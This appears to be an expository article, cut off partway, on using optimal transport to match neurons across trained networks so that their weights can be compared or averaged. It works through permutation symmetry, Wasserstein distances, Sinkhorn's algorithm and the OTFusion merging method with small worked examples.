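# Optimal transport for aligning, comparing and merging the weights of trained neural networks

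## Why two trained networks cannot be compared weight by weight

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics concerned with the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. In machine learning, it can match the internal units of one trained neural network to those of another. Once the units are matched, averaging the two networks' weights can produce a single working network. A match also gives some evidence about whether two separately trained networks came to represent the same things. But a successful merge does not by itself show that the networks have anything in common internally.

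Both uses are hard because a weight's position carries almost no meaning. The weight in row 7, column 12 of one network is usually unrelated to the weight in the same position in another.

### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through a series of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

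A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every input. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes weight space, where most merging methods operate, from activation space, where most attempts to interpret networks operate. A neuron can be described in weight space by its incoming and outgoing weights, or in activation space by its activations on a chosen set of inputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge in an image or the language of a sentence, and it may or may not correspond to a single neuron.

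Training must start from random weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that if all the neurons in a layer started out identical, they would all perform the same computation, and the layer would behave as if it had one neuron. Random weights make the neurons different, but they also determine arbitrarily which neuron ends up with which role. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) states that if the starting weights are independent and follow the same distribution within each layer, training is as likely to end at any reordering of a solution's neurons as at the solution itself.

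### Permutation symmetry

Let a_(l-1) be the list of activations entering layer l, W_l the layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron, and b_l its biases. The layer computes

a_l = σ(W_l a_(l-1) + b_l),

where σ applies the same function to each entry separately. A permutation matrix P_l has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by P_l reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose P_l^T restores the original order. In the notation of Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reordering the neurons of all hidden layers at once means replacing

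W_l by P_l W_l P_(l-1)^T, and b_l by P_l b_l.

The left factor reorders the rows, which are the neurons of layer l, and the right factor reorders the columns so that each weight still multiplies the same activation as before.

To see that the function stays the same, suppose the layer below outputs its activations in the shuffled order, P_(l-1) a_(l-1). Layer l then computes σ(P_l W_l P_(l-1)^T P_(l-1) a_(l-1) + P_l b_l). P_(l-1)^T and P_(l-1) cancel, which leaves σ(P_l (W_l a_(l-1) + b_l)). Because σ applies the same function to each entry, P_l can move outside it, and the result is P_l a_l, the old activations in a new order. The next layer undoes that order in the same way. Inputs and outputs have fixed meanings (this pixel, that class), so the first and last permutations, P_0 and P_L, are the identity, and the network's output does not change for any input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa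 (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit Hecht-Nielsen with noting this symmetry in 1990.

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Ten neurons have 3,628,800. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. This gives too many combinations to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at roughly 10^3,500 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

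Reordering neurons preserves a network's function for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately and identically. In ReLU networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves the function. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, within a broad class of smooth maps, every map of the whole weight space that preserves the function combines reordering with positive rescaling. Individual networks can still have accidental redundancy. For example, a neuron that never fires can have any outgoing weights. Transformers have additional symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

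### A network with two hidden neurons

Take two networks with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. In network A the hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the first responds only to x1 and the second only to x2. Their outgoing weights are +1 and −1. Network B has hidden neurons (0, 1.1) and (0.9, 0), with outgoing weights −1 and +1. Writing r for ReLU:

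| Network | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Outgoing weights | Function | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1, −1 | r(x1) − r(x2) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1.1) | (0.9, 0) | −1, +1 | 0.9 r(x1) − 1.1 r(x2) | 0.7 |
| Plain average of A and B | (0.5, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reordered | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1, +1 | r(x1) − r(x2) | 1 |
| Average of reordered A and B | (0, 1.05) | (0.95, 0) | −1, +1 | 0.95 r(x1) − 1.05 r(x2) | 0.85 |

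Networks A and B compute nearly the same function, but averaging their weights directly gives a network that outputs zero for every input. This average pairs A's neuron for x1 with B's neuron for x2, so their incoming weights blend into something neither network had, and their outgoing weights cancel. Swapping A's two neurons first doesn't change A's function, and it pairs each neuron with its counterpart in B. The average is then a sensible network between the two.

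Comparing the networks weight by weight fails for the same reason as averaging them. The squared differences between corresponding weights sum to 12.02 for A and B as they stand, and to 0.02 after the swap. An entry-by-entry similarity score would make the networks look very different, although the real difference is ten per cent on two weights.

The same failure occurs without network B. Averaging A with a reordered copy of itself gives two identical hidden neurons, (0.5, 0.5), with outgoing weights of zero, so the average also outputs only zero. Song and Zheng (2026) make the general point in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the midpoint between a network and a permuted version of itself usually computes a function far from the one both endpoints compute.

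Differences in scale also distort the average. Multiplying the incoming weights of B's first neuron by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten gives (0, 11) and −0.1 without changing B's function. But averaging this neuron with its correct partner in A gives (0, 6) and −0.55, which contributes −3.3 r(x2) instead of the correct −1.05 r(x2). Neuron order seems to matter more in practice. When Deng and colleagues averaged two image classifiers, each trained on a separate set of 1,000 pictures, correcting only the scales still left a clear rise in loss near the midpoint. Correcting the order removed the rise, and correcting both was slightly better than correcting the order alone.

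The toy example is simplified in that each neuron has a nearly perfect match. Every network can be reordered without changing its function, but this does not imply that two separately trained networks are even roughly reorderings of each other. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, expected partial correspondences to be more likely in practice, with one neuron in A resembling several in B, especially where the layers differ in size. They therefore used transport plans, which can split a neuron's match among several neurons, instead of permutations, which match neurons one to one.

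Ito and co-workers found earlier in 2026 that plain averaging of independently trained networks can work without any reordering of neurons if the networks are wide enough, with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer in one case. Each model's weights nearly cancel the other model's activations, so the two computations run side by side inside the averaged network and add up at the end. The signal shrinks from layer to layer, so the output needs rescaling before it gives usable probabilities. Ito and colleagues are now looking for permutations that produce this near-cancellation at smaller widths, which is roughly the opposite of looking for neurons that resemble each other.

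### What a correspondence is for

Researchers asked whether separately trained networks learn the same representations before they became interested in merging them. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) traces this question to work from 2016 that matched neurons across image networks. It also cites a 2024 test on five independently trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, in which only 1–5% of neurons met the criterion for having a counterpart in the other copies. However, two networks could spread the same feature over different combinations of neurons, and a test that compares single neurons would miss it.

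The practical question is how to get one network out of several, and there are three established answers with very different costs.

An ensemble keeps all the networks, runs each on every input and averages their outputs. It doesn't require matching neurons between networks, because the outputs are already in the same order in every network. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks, which Singh and Jaggi consider prohibitive for many applications.

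Distillation trains a network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more existing networks, its teachers. It needs no correspondence either, and the student takes no more computation to run than any other network of its size. But Singh and Jaggi note that training it takes essentially as much computation as training from scratch. Distillation also needs suitable data, which may be private or no longer available. Developers of large models still use it. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and GLM-5 among the recent language models that use a form of distillation to combine or recover abilities. In this form, the teacher grades text the student has written.

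Merging combines the weights themselves into one network. The result costs as much to run as one of the originals. In the one-shot case no gradient training takes place during or after the merge, so building it is cheap as well: Singh and Jaggi aligned and averaged six image classifiers in about 15 seconds on one graphics processor. What merging lacks is any assurance that the result works, and for independently trained networks that depends heavily on the alignment. (Singh and Jaggi call the operation fusion. Cai and colleagues use that word more broadly and count distillation as fusion too.)

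In the two-neuron example, an ensemble of A and B outputs 0.95 r(x1) − 1.05 r(x2) using four hidden neurons. The aligned average computes the same function with two, which is the goal of merging. The agreement is exact only because matched neurons happen to have equal outgoing weights. In general, averaging weights layer by layer is not the same as averaging outputs, and the difference can grow with depth.

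### Why a shared starting point helps

Most merging today avoids the alignment problem. People fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model (train each a little further on narrower data) and average the copies. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, are merges, and says that the open-source community most often combines copies fine-tuned for different tasks.

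This is an easier problem because the copies begin with their neurons in the same order. Pretraining has already given each neuron a role, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reassign it. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) offers some direct evidence. In the Qwen2.5, Llama3 and Qwen3-MoE families of language models, a small set of especially important neurons stays largely the same between the base model and the version tuned to follow instructions, though the overlap is substantially lower in Gemma3.

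Distance matters as well. Suppose the gradient of the loss never changes faster than a constant K times the distance moved. Then, for any two sets of weights θ1 and θ2,

loss(½(θ1 + θ2)) ≤ ½ loss(θ1) + ½ loss(θ2) + (K/8) ‖θ1 − θ2‖².

Song and Zheng use this bound to explain why fine-tuned copies average well. The copies have not moved far apart, so the last term is small. The bound gives no guarantee for distant networks, though they may still average well. It also assumes a smooth loss, which a ReLU network does not strictly have.

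Two networks trained from the same random starting weights may still not be comparable weight by weight. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two identical copies of a small image classifier on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one copy. Changing a single weight at the start of training made the copies diverge so much that loss rose sharply on the straight line between the two trained networks. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect. Reordering the neurons after training did not reduce the rise in loss, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons shuffled. A better matching algorithm might have found an ordering that theirs missed, though Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely.

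Experiments have found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always help. For MultiBERT, a set of language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest rises in loss on two of the five tasks. OLMo, a larger language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable in some cases after longer pretraining. Two fine-tuned copies of one model are therefore usually, but not always, safe to average without alignment.

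## Treating a layer as a probability measure

A weight matrix lists a layer's neurons in an arbitrary order. Optimal transport ignores this order by treating each neuron as a point in space and the layer as a cloud of points with a total mass of one. Two layers that differ only in the order of their neurons therefore give the same cloud. For any other pair, optimal transport measures how far the mass of one cloud must move to turn it into the other.

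### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

Let x_1, …, x_n be vectors describing the n neurons of a layer in network A. For now, each vector holds one neuron's incoming weights. The layer's empirical measure is

μ_A = (1/n) (δ(x_1) + … + δ(x_n)),

where δ(x) stands for one unit of mass at the point x. A layer of network B with neurons y_1, …, y_m has a measure μ_B of the same form, with mass 1/m at each point. Equal masses are a choice. Singh and Jaggi adopted them and left the alternative, giving more mass to more important neurons, for future work.

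The ground cost C_ij is the price of moving one unit of mass from x_i to y_j, usually the squared distance ‖x_i − y_j‖². A transport plan T is a table with n rows and m columns, in which T_ij is the mass that moves from x_i to y_j. Its entries cannot be negative, and they must satisfy the marginal constraints

Σ_j T_ij = 1/n for every i, and Σ_i T_ij = 1/m for every j.

In other words, every neuron of A sends out all its mass and every neuron of B receives exactly its share. The plan costs Σ_ij T_ij C_ij in total. An optimal plan has the lowest possible cost, and the square root of that cost is the Wasserstein distance:

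W(μ_A, μ_B) = √( min_T Σ_ij T_ij C_ij ).

The standard textbook, *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018), compares the problem to shipping raw material from warehouses to factories at the lowest total price. It also proves that W is a distance in the strict sense. It is symmetric, it is zero only when the two measures are identical, and going through a third measure never gives a shorter route. (Some papers on merging use the same name for the cost without the square root.)

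In the two-neuron example, the incoming weights give these ground costs:

| | B's neuron 1, (0, 1.1) | B's neuron 2, (0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1, (1, 0) | 2.21 | 0.01 |
| A's neuron 2, (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1.81 |

Each neuron has mass 1/2. If A's first neuron sends mass t to B's first neuron, the marginal constraints determine the rest of the plan: A's first neuron sends 1/2 − t to B's second, and A's second neuron sends 1/2 − t to B's first and t to B's second. The total cost is therefore

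(2.21 + 1.81) t + (0.01 + 0.01)(1/2 − t) = 0.01 + 4t.

The optimal plan has t = 0, which is the swap that repaired the average earlier. Its transport cost is 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Pairing the neurons in their stored order corresponds to t = 1/2 and has a transport cost of 2.01.

### When the best plan is a permutation

The definition allows a neuron to split its mass, but the best plan in the example does not split any. Whenever the two layers have the same width n and uniform mass, at least one of the cheapest plans splits no mass. This is because the cost is a linear function of the plan, and the marginal constraints confine the plan to a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a corner. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners here are exactly the permutation matrices divided by n, which send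 all of each neuron's mass to a single neuron. In the example, the polytope is the interval from t = 0 to t = 1/2, and its two ends are the two possible orderings.

Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that this lets standard solvers find the best permutation efficiently by searching the larger set of plans, without trying all n! orderings. The efficiency applies to one layer at a time. According to Singh and Jaggi, choosing the permutations of all layers jointly remains intractable for deep networks.

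With unequal widths, permutations no longer exist and some splitting may be unavoidable. Suppose B has a third hidden neuron with incoming weights (0, 0.9). It costs 1.81 to reach from A's first neuron and 0.01 from A's second. Each neuron of A still has mass 1/2, but each neuron of B now has mass 1/3. The cheapest plan is:

| | (0, 1.1) | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's (1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
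| A's (0, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

B's only neuron for x1 can absorb 1/3 of the mass, and A's neuron for x1 has 1/2 to send. The remaining 1/6 has to go to a neuron for x2, and this small share accounts for nearly all of the cost:

(1/3)(0.01) + (1/3)(0.01) + (1/6)(0.01) + (1/6)(1.81) = 0.31.

The distance rises from 0.1 to about 0.56, although every neuron in each network has a close counterpart in the other. The networks differ in how many neurons they have for each input. If B's neuron for x1 had mass 1/2 and the other two had 1/4 each, the cost would be 0.01 again. A large Wasserstein distance between layers of different widths may therefore reflect different proportions of neurons rather than different kinds.

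The forced match would also damage a merge. B's new neuron receives half its mass from each of A's neurons, so it would be merged with their average, (0.5, 0.5), which responds equally to both inputs and resembles neither original. Partial transport avoids such pairings by letting some mass stay unmatched.

### Exact solvers and Sinkhorn's algorithm

Finding the optimal plan is a linear program, a minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, and it can be solved exactly. The Hungarian algorithm handles layers of equal width with uniform mass, and the network simplex method handles the general case. Their running time grows roughly with the cube of the width, so doubling the width makes them take about eight times as long. This was not a problem for Singh and Jaggi, whose layers had at most 600 neurons.

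Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier by rewarding plans that spread their mass. It minimises

Σ_ij T_ij C_ij − ε H(T), with H(T) = −Σ_ij T_ij (log T_ij − 1).

H is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the mass is more evenly spread, and ε > 0 sets the size of the reward. The new problem has exactly one solution, and it has a simple form:

T_ij = u_i exp(−C_ij/ε) v_j,

with one positive factor u_i per row and one v_j per column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors by alternation. It starts from the table of exp(−C_ij/ε), rescales every row to have the correct sum, then rescales every column, which disturbs the rows slightly, and repeats until both sets of sums are right. Every step is a multiplication of a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do quickly.

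The price is a blurred match. In the two-neuron example, the formula for T implies that each neuron sends a fraction 1/(1 + exp(2/ε)) of its mass to the wrong partner:

| ε | Mass sent to the wrong partner | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0% | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.046 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.248 |
| 10 | 45.0% | 0.910 |
| Without limit | 50% | 1.010 |

As ε grows, the plan approaches the uniform one, which matches each neuron equally to every neuron in the other layer and so contains no information about which neurons correspond. As ε shrinks, the plan approaches an exact optimum, but Sinkhorn's algorithm converges more slowly. The numbers exp(−C_ij/ε) can also round to zero, which leads to division by zero. Working with logarithms partly solves this.

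In *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, Altschuler and colleagues (2017) were the first to prove that Sinkhorn's algorithm approximates the optimal cost in time nearly proportional to the n² entries of the cost table. Their bound on the time needed to come within τ of the optimum grows as n²/τ³, up to logarithmic factors. Dvurechensky and colleagues (2018) improved this to n²/τ² in *Computational Optimal Transport*. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the bound by slightly more than four, if the required accuracy and the largest ground cost stay the same. Halving the permitted error multiplies the improved bound by another factor of four.

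When matching neurons, the blur that regularisation adds to a plan can matter more than the speed it gains. Singh and Jaggi found that merges built on regularised plans were slightly less accurate than those built on exact ones. In *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020) worried that smoothing would obscure permutations, so they used a variant whose repeated Sinkhorn steps converge to an exact solution.

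### Describing a neuron by its weights or its activations

The optimal plan depends on the ground cost, and therefore on the vector used to represent each neuron. Using a neuron's incoming weights as this vector requires no data, which suits cases where the training data are private.

The alternative is to run the same inputs through both networks and record each neuron's activations as a vector with one entry per input. Li and colleagues treat a neuron as a function a(x) of the network's input. The squared distance between neurons a and b is the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over the inputs, which they estimate from a sample. They prefer this to comparing weights because the relationship between a deep network's weights and the function it computes is hard to analyse. A neuron's activation also reflects the computation in all the layers before it, while its incoming weights describe only how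 it combines the previous layer's outputs.

The result can depend on the choice of inputs. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron's activations in the two-neuron example equal its incoming weights, so the costs and the best plan are the same as before. For the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), x1 always equals x2, so both of A's neurons have activations (1, 2), while B's have (1.1, 2.2) and (0.9, 1.8). All four ground costs are then 0.05, so every plan is optimal and the correct match cannot be identified from these activations.

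A modest sample of inputs seems to be enough for merging. Singh and Jaggi typically used 100 to 400 unlabelled inputs, and as few as 25 gave better results than averaging without alignment. Their merged networks were about equally accurate whether they matched neurons by weights or by activations. However, matching by activations could favour particular kinds of input if they make up most of the sample.

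Neither description includes a neuron's outgoing weights, so two neurons with identical incoming weights have a ground cost of zero under both, even if one adds to the output and the other subtracts from it. Averaging such a pair would cancel their contributions.

### Deeper layers have no shared coordinates

Comparing incoming weights works in the first hidden layer because both networks receive the same inputs in the same order, so the first coordinate of every neuron's weight vector is its weight on x1. In the next layer, the first coordinate is the weight on the first hidden neuron, which may compute a different function in each network.

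The output neurons of A and B both add the signal from x1 and subtract the signal from x2, even though their incoming weights are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). To compare these weights, one first has to know which hidden neuron of A corresponds to which hidden neuron of B. The first layer's transport plan provides this correspondence.

Akash, Li and García Trillos (2022), in *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, build this dependence into the definition of a neuron. A neuron in layer l is a pair: the measure of layer l − 1, and a function w that assigns a weight to each neuron in that layer. If T* is the optimal plan between the two networks' previous layers, the ground cost between neurons with weights w and w′ is

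c(w, w′) = Σ_qs (w_q − w′_s)² T*_qs.

The sum compares two weights only to the extent that T* matches the neurons they come from. For the two output neurons, matching the hidden neurons in their stored order gives a cost of (1/2)(2²) + (1/2)(2²) = 4, while the correct plan, which swaps the hidden neurons, gives 0. The input layer needs no matching, so the calculation can start there and move up one layer at a time, but a mistake in an early layer then distorts the costs in every layer above it. Comparing neurons by their activations avoids this dependence because the coordinates are then inputs, which both networks share at every depth.

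The Gromov–Wasserstein distance removes the need for shared coordinates in a different way. It never measures the distance from a neuron of A to a neuron of B. It starts from two tables of distances, D between pairs of neurons within A and D′ between pairs within B, and finds the plan that best preserves them. Its square is

min_T Σ (D_ii′ − D′_jj′)² T_ij T_i′j′,

where the sum runs over all neurons i and i′ of A and all neurons j and j′ of B. A plan is cheap if neurons that are close together in A go to neurons that are close together in B. Shuffling the previous layer reorders the coordinates of all neurons in the same way, and this leaves the distances between them unchanged. The comparison therefore works even if nobody has aligned the previous layer.

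This freedom can make the match ambiguous and makes the problem harder to solve. In the two-neuron example, the distance between the neurons is 1.414 in A and 1.421 in B. Both matches preserve it equally well, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance cannot be used to identify the correct one. Rotating all the neurons in a layer also leaves the Gromov–Wasserstein distance unchanged, but only some rotations preserve the function of a ReLU network. For example, a layer with neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) is at distance zero from one with neurons (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), although the second pair responds to different combinations of the inputs. Because T appears twice in each term, the problem is no longer linear, and it can have many local minima. In general it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical methods apply Sinkhorn's algorithm repeatedly and may not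 find the best solution.

Akash and colleagues use a cost of the Gromov–Wasserstein type only for recurrent weights, which feed a hidden layer's activations back into the same layer at each step of a sequence. The rows and columns of these weights both refer to the layer being aligned, so the unknown plan enters the cost twice. For the ordinary incoming weights of the same networks, they use the plan from the layer below. On handwritten digits read as sequences, merged networks reached 81.4% accuracy when the matching included the recurrent weights and 29.4% when it ignored them, compared with 96.7% for the original networks. On a news classification task, including the recurrent weights raised accuracy only from 55.6% to 61.0%.

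### Two ways to average two measures

There are two natural averages of the measures μ_A and μ_B, and they correspond to different ways of combining networks.

The mixture, ½μ_A + ½μ_B, keeps every point where it is and halves its mass. In the two-neuron example it has four points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1.1) and (0.9, 0), each with mass 1/4. Computing it requires no matching.

The Wasserstein barycenter moves the points instead. It is the measure μ that minimises

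λ_A W(μ, μ_A)² + λ_B W(μ, μ_B)²,

where the weights λ_A and λ_B add up to one. For two layers of equal width with uniform mass, one finds the optimal permutation and places a point between each matched pair. With equal weights, the example gives (0.95, 0) and (0, 1.05), each with mass 1/2. These are the hidden neurons of the aligned average in the earlier table. The sum above is 0.0025 for the barycenter and 0.005 for the mixture.

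If the widths differ, the unrestricted barycenter has one point for every nonzero entry in the plan, which can be almost as many points as the two layers have neurons combined. The example with three neurons in B would produce four points, including the unhelpful blend (0.5, 0.45). Merging methods therefore fix the number of points in advance so the result has the intended width.

A two-layer network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, makes the difference between the two averages exact. In the mean-field description, each hidden neuron is a point that includes its outgoing weight a as well as its incoming weights w, and the network divides the sum by the number of neurons N:

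f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x).

This is the average of a σ(w · x) over the measure of the layer. The measure therefore determines the function completely, and neither the order of the neurons nor their number matters beyond that. (To write A this way, its outgoing weights must be +2 and −2, since N is 2.)

Because f is an average over the measure, mixing two measures mixes their functions in the same proportions. The mixture ½μ_A + ½μ_B computes ½f_A(x) + ½f_B(x), which is the output of an ensemble of A and B. If A and B have N neurons each, the mixture has 2N, so the ensemble is a single network of twice the width. The same construction works for deeper networks if the weights between A's neurons and B's neurons are zero. The very wide networks that Ito and colleagues averaged without reordering come closer to a mixture than to a barycenter, because both computations continue in parallel.

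The barycenter keeps the original width but generally computes a different function from the ensemble, because a σ(w · x) is not linear in a and w together. Suppose a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 is matched with one whose weights are both 3. For positive x they contribute x and 9x, which the ensemble averages to 5x. The barycenter's neuron has weights of 2 and contributes 4x. An aligned average therefore only approximates an ensemble, at half its width, and the approximation is better when matched neurons are closer together.

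The mean-field view also suggests why two training runs might end with similar measures. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) draws on earlier results for wide two-layer networks trained in small steps. During this training, the neurons evolve almost independently, and their distribution stays close to the solution of a differential equation. Two runs with the same settings then behave like two random samples from one distribution, which get closer in Wasserstein distance as the width grows. The standard assumptions include a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, although a weaker condition can replace boundedness. The results also cover only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the measure of one layer does not determine the function, because its coordinates have no meaning without the previous layer.

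### Rescaling changes the distance but not the function

A two-layer network's measure determines its function, but different measures can give the same function. For example, the earlier tenfold rescaling of B's first neuron does not change B's function, but it moves the neuron's point from (0, 1.1) to (0, 11). The Wasserstein distance between B and its rescaled copy is 7.0, whereas A and B, which compute different functions, are only 0.1 apart.

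Here the rescaling increases the distance but leaves the correct match optimal, whereas in other cases it can make a wrong match optimal. Take a layer with neurons (1, 0) and (2, 1), and a copy in which the first neuron is scaled by four to (4, 0) and its outgoing weight is divided by four. Matching each neuron to its own copy gives a mean squared distance of (1/2)(9 + 0) = 4.5. The wrong match pairs (1, 0) with (2, 1) and (2, 1) with (4, 0), which gives (1/2)(2 + 5) = 3.5. Optimal transport would therefore choose the wrong permutation, even though the two networks are functionally identical.

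Rescaling also multiplies the neuron's activation by the same factor as its incoming weights. In a deeper network, it shrinks the weights from that neuron to every neuron in the next layer.

One remedy is to give all neurons a common scale before matching them, for example by dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. This leaves the function unchanged and gives the two layers in the last example identical measures. For activations, replacing distance with correlation has a similar effect, because positive rescaling doesn't change correlation. Khosla and Williams define a correlation-based score alongside their distance.

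Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their ground costs do not account for rescaling. They expect little harm when the networks have been trained on the same data, since earlier work suggests that stochastic gradient descent tends to balance the weights across layers. They consider the assumption less safe for networks trained on different kinds of data, and these are among the networks people most want to merge.

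## Merging networks layer by layer with transport plans

A transport plan between two layers can be used to rewrite one network in the neuron order of the other, so that their weights can be averaged. Singh and Jaggi built a merging algorithm on this idea, which later papers call OTFusion. They presented it at a workshop in 2019 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The algorithm merges networks without training. When the parent networks had learned from the same data, the merged network was less accurate than either of them until Singh and Jaggi trained it further. In tests where the parents had learned from different data, it beat both without further training.

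### The four steps

OTFusion leaves network B as it is and re-expresses network A in B's neuron order, starting at the first hidden layer and moving towards the output. Let layer l have n_l neurons in A and m_l in B, all with equal mass within their layer, and let T_l be the transport plan between them. The algorithm repeats four steps for each layer:

1. Carry the previous layer's plan into A's incoming weights: Ŵ_l = m_(l-1) W_l^A T_(l-1). The columns of W_l^A follow the order of A's neurons in the layer below, and this multiplication puts them in B's order.
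2. Compute the ground costs and solve for the plan T_l. When matching by weights, the costs compare the rows of Ŵ_l with the rows of W_l^B. When matching by activations, they compare the activations of the two original networks.
3. Put A's neurons in B's order: W̃_l = m_l T_l^T Ŵ_l.
4. Average the weights: W_l = ½(W̃_l + W_l^B), or use another mixing proportion.

Step 1 changes nothing in the first hidden layer because the inputs need no matching. The outputs don't need matching either, but Singh and Jaggi had the algorithm compute a plan for the output layer as a check, and it matched almost every output to itself.

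In the two-neuron example, the plan T_1 sends each neuron's mass of 1/2 to the opposite position, so multiplying T_1 by m_1 = 2 gives a permutation matrix. Step 3 reorders A's hidden neurons to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and step 1, applied to the output layer, reorders their outgoing weights to −1 and +1. Averaging the result with B then gives the working network from the earlier table.

The published algorithm uses the Euclidean distance, not its square, as the ground cost, so its plan can differ from the one that defines the Wasserstein barycenter. If both costs give the same permutation for a layer matched by weights, step 4 produces the barycenter. In their experiments, Singh and Jaggi set all biases to zero and left out batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each neuron's activations during training.

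To merge more than two networks, OTFusion starts from a provisional merged network, such as one of the parents, aligns every parent to it, and averages the aligned weights once. The result can therefore depend on the starting network. A true barycenter of several layers is harder to compute because the best plans depend on the merged neurons, which in turn depend on the plans. Akash and colleagues solve for both in a single barycenter problem for each layer, which also lets them choose the merged network's widths freely.

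### Unequal widths and a test with duplicated neurons

OTFusion can merge networks of different widths, as long as they have the same number of layers. The merged network has the same widths as B. If A is wider, the transport plan moves mass from several of its neurons to the same neuron of B, and step 3 combines them into a weighted average. If A is narrower, each of its neurons contributes to several neurons of B.

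The formulas have a problem in this case, which a simple test exposes. If we widen network A from the example by storing each hidden neuron twice and halving its outgoing weights, the widened network computes the same function. Aligning A to it should be easy, since each neuron can divide its mass between its two copies at zero transport cost.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Outgoing weights | Output at (2, 1) |
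|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1) | +1, −1 | 1 |
| A, widened | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | +½, +½, −½, −½ | 1 |
| A, aligned to its widened copy | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| Average of the last two | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | +¾, +¾, −¾, −¾ | 1.5 |

The aligned network's output is twice what it should be. Steps 1 and 3 both multiply by B's width, so both take averages over A's neurons. Averaging is correct for incoming weights, because each copy of a neuron should have the same incoming weights as the original. But a neuron in the next layer adds up its inputs, so when there are twice as many inputs, each outgoing weight has to be half as large. In a ReLU network without biases, every further hidden layer doubles the output, so three hidden layers multiply it by eight. Aligning the widened network to A instead halves the output at every hidden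 layer.

Multiplying all outputs by the same positive factor does not change which class scores highest, so testing the accuracy of the aligned network alone would not reveal the error. The error matters once the weights are averaged with B's, because it gives one parent more influence than the chosen mixing proportion specifies.

Multiplying by A's width instead of B's in step 1 changes the outgoing weights to +½, +½, −½ and −½, which makes the average with the widened network exact. Morelli and Eckstein (2026), in *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks*, instead define the alignment with A's masses in step 3. Each copy then keeps its full outgoing weight but has half the original incoming weights, which preserves the output of a ReLU network. Averaging this version with the widened network gives 1.125 at (2, 1), which is closer to the correct value of 1. The remaining error arises because the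 two networks divide the scale differently between incoming and outgoing weights.

It is unclear whether the released code corrects for the doubling. Every sample command in Singh and Jaggi's README switches on options called "correction" and "past-correction", which the README does not define. These could be the normalisation already in the formulas or a further adjustment. The sample commands merge only networks of equal width, where an exact plan can be a permutation and the doubling does not arise.

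### Networks trained on the same data

The main experiments with networks trained on the same data used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Singh and Jaggi trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), starting each training run from different random weights. VGG11 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet18 also has skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. In both, the unit to match is a channel, which applies one filter at every position in the image.

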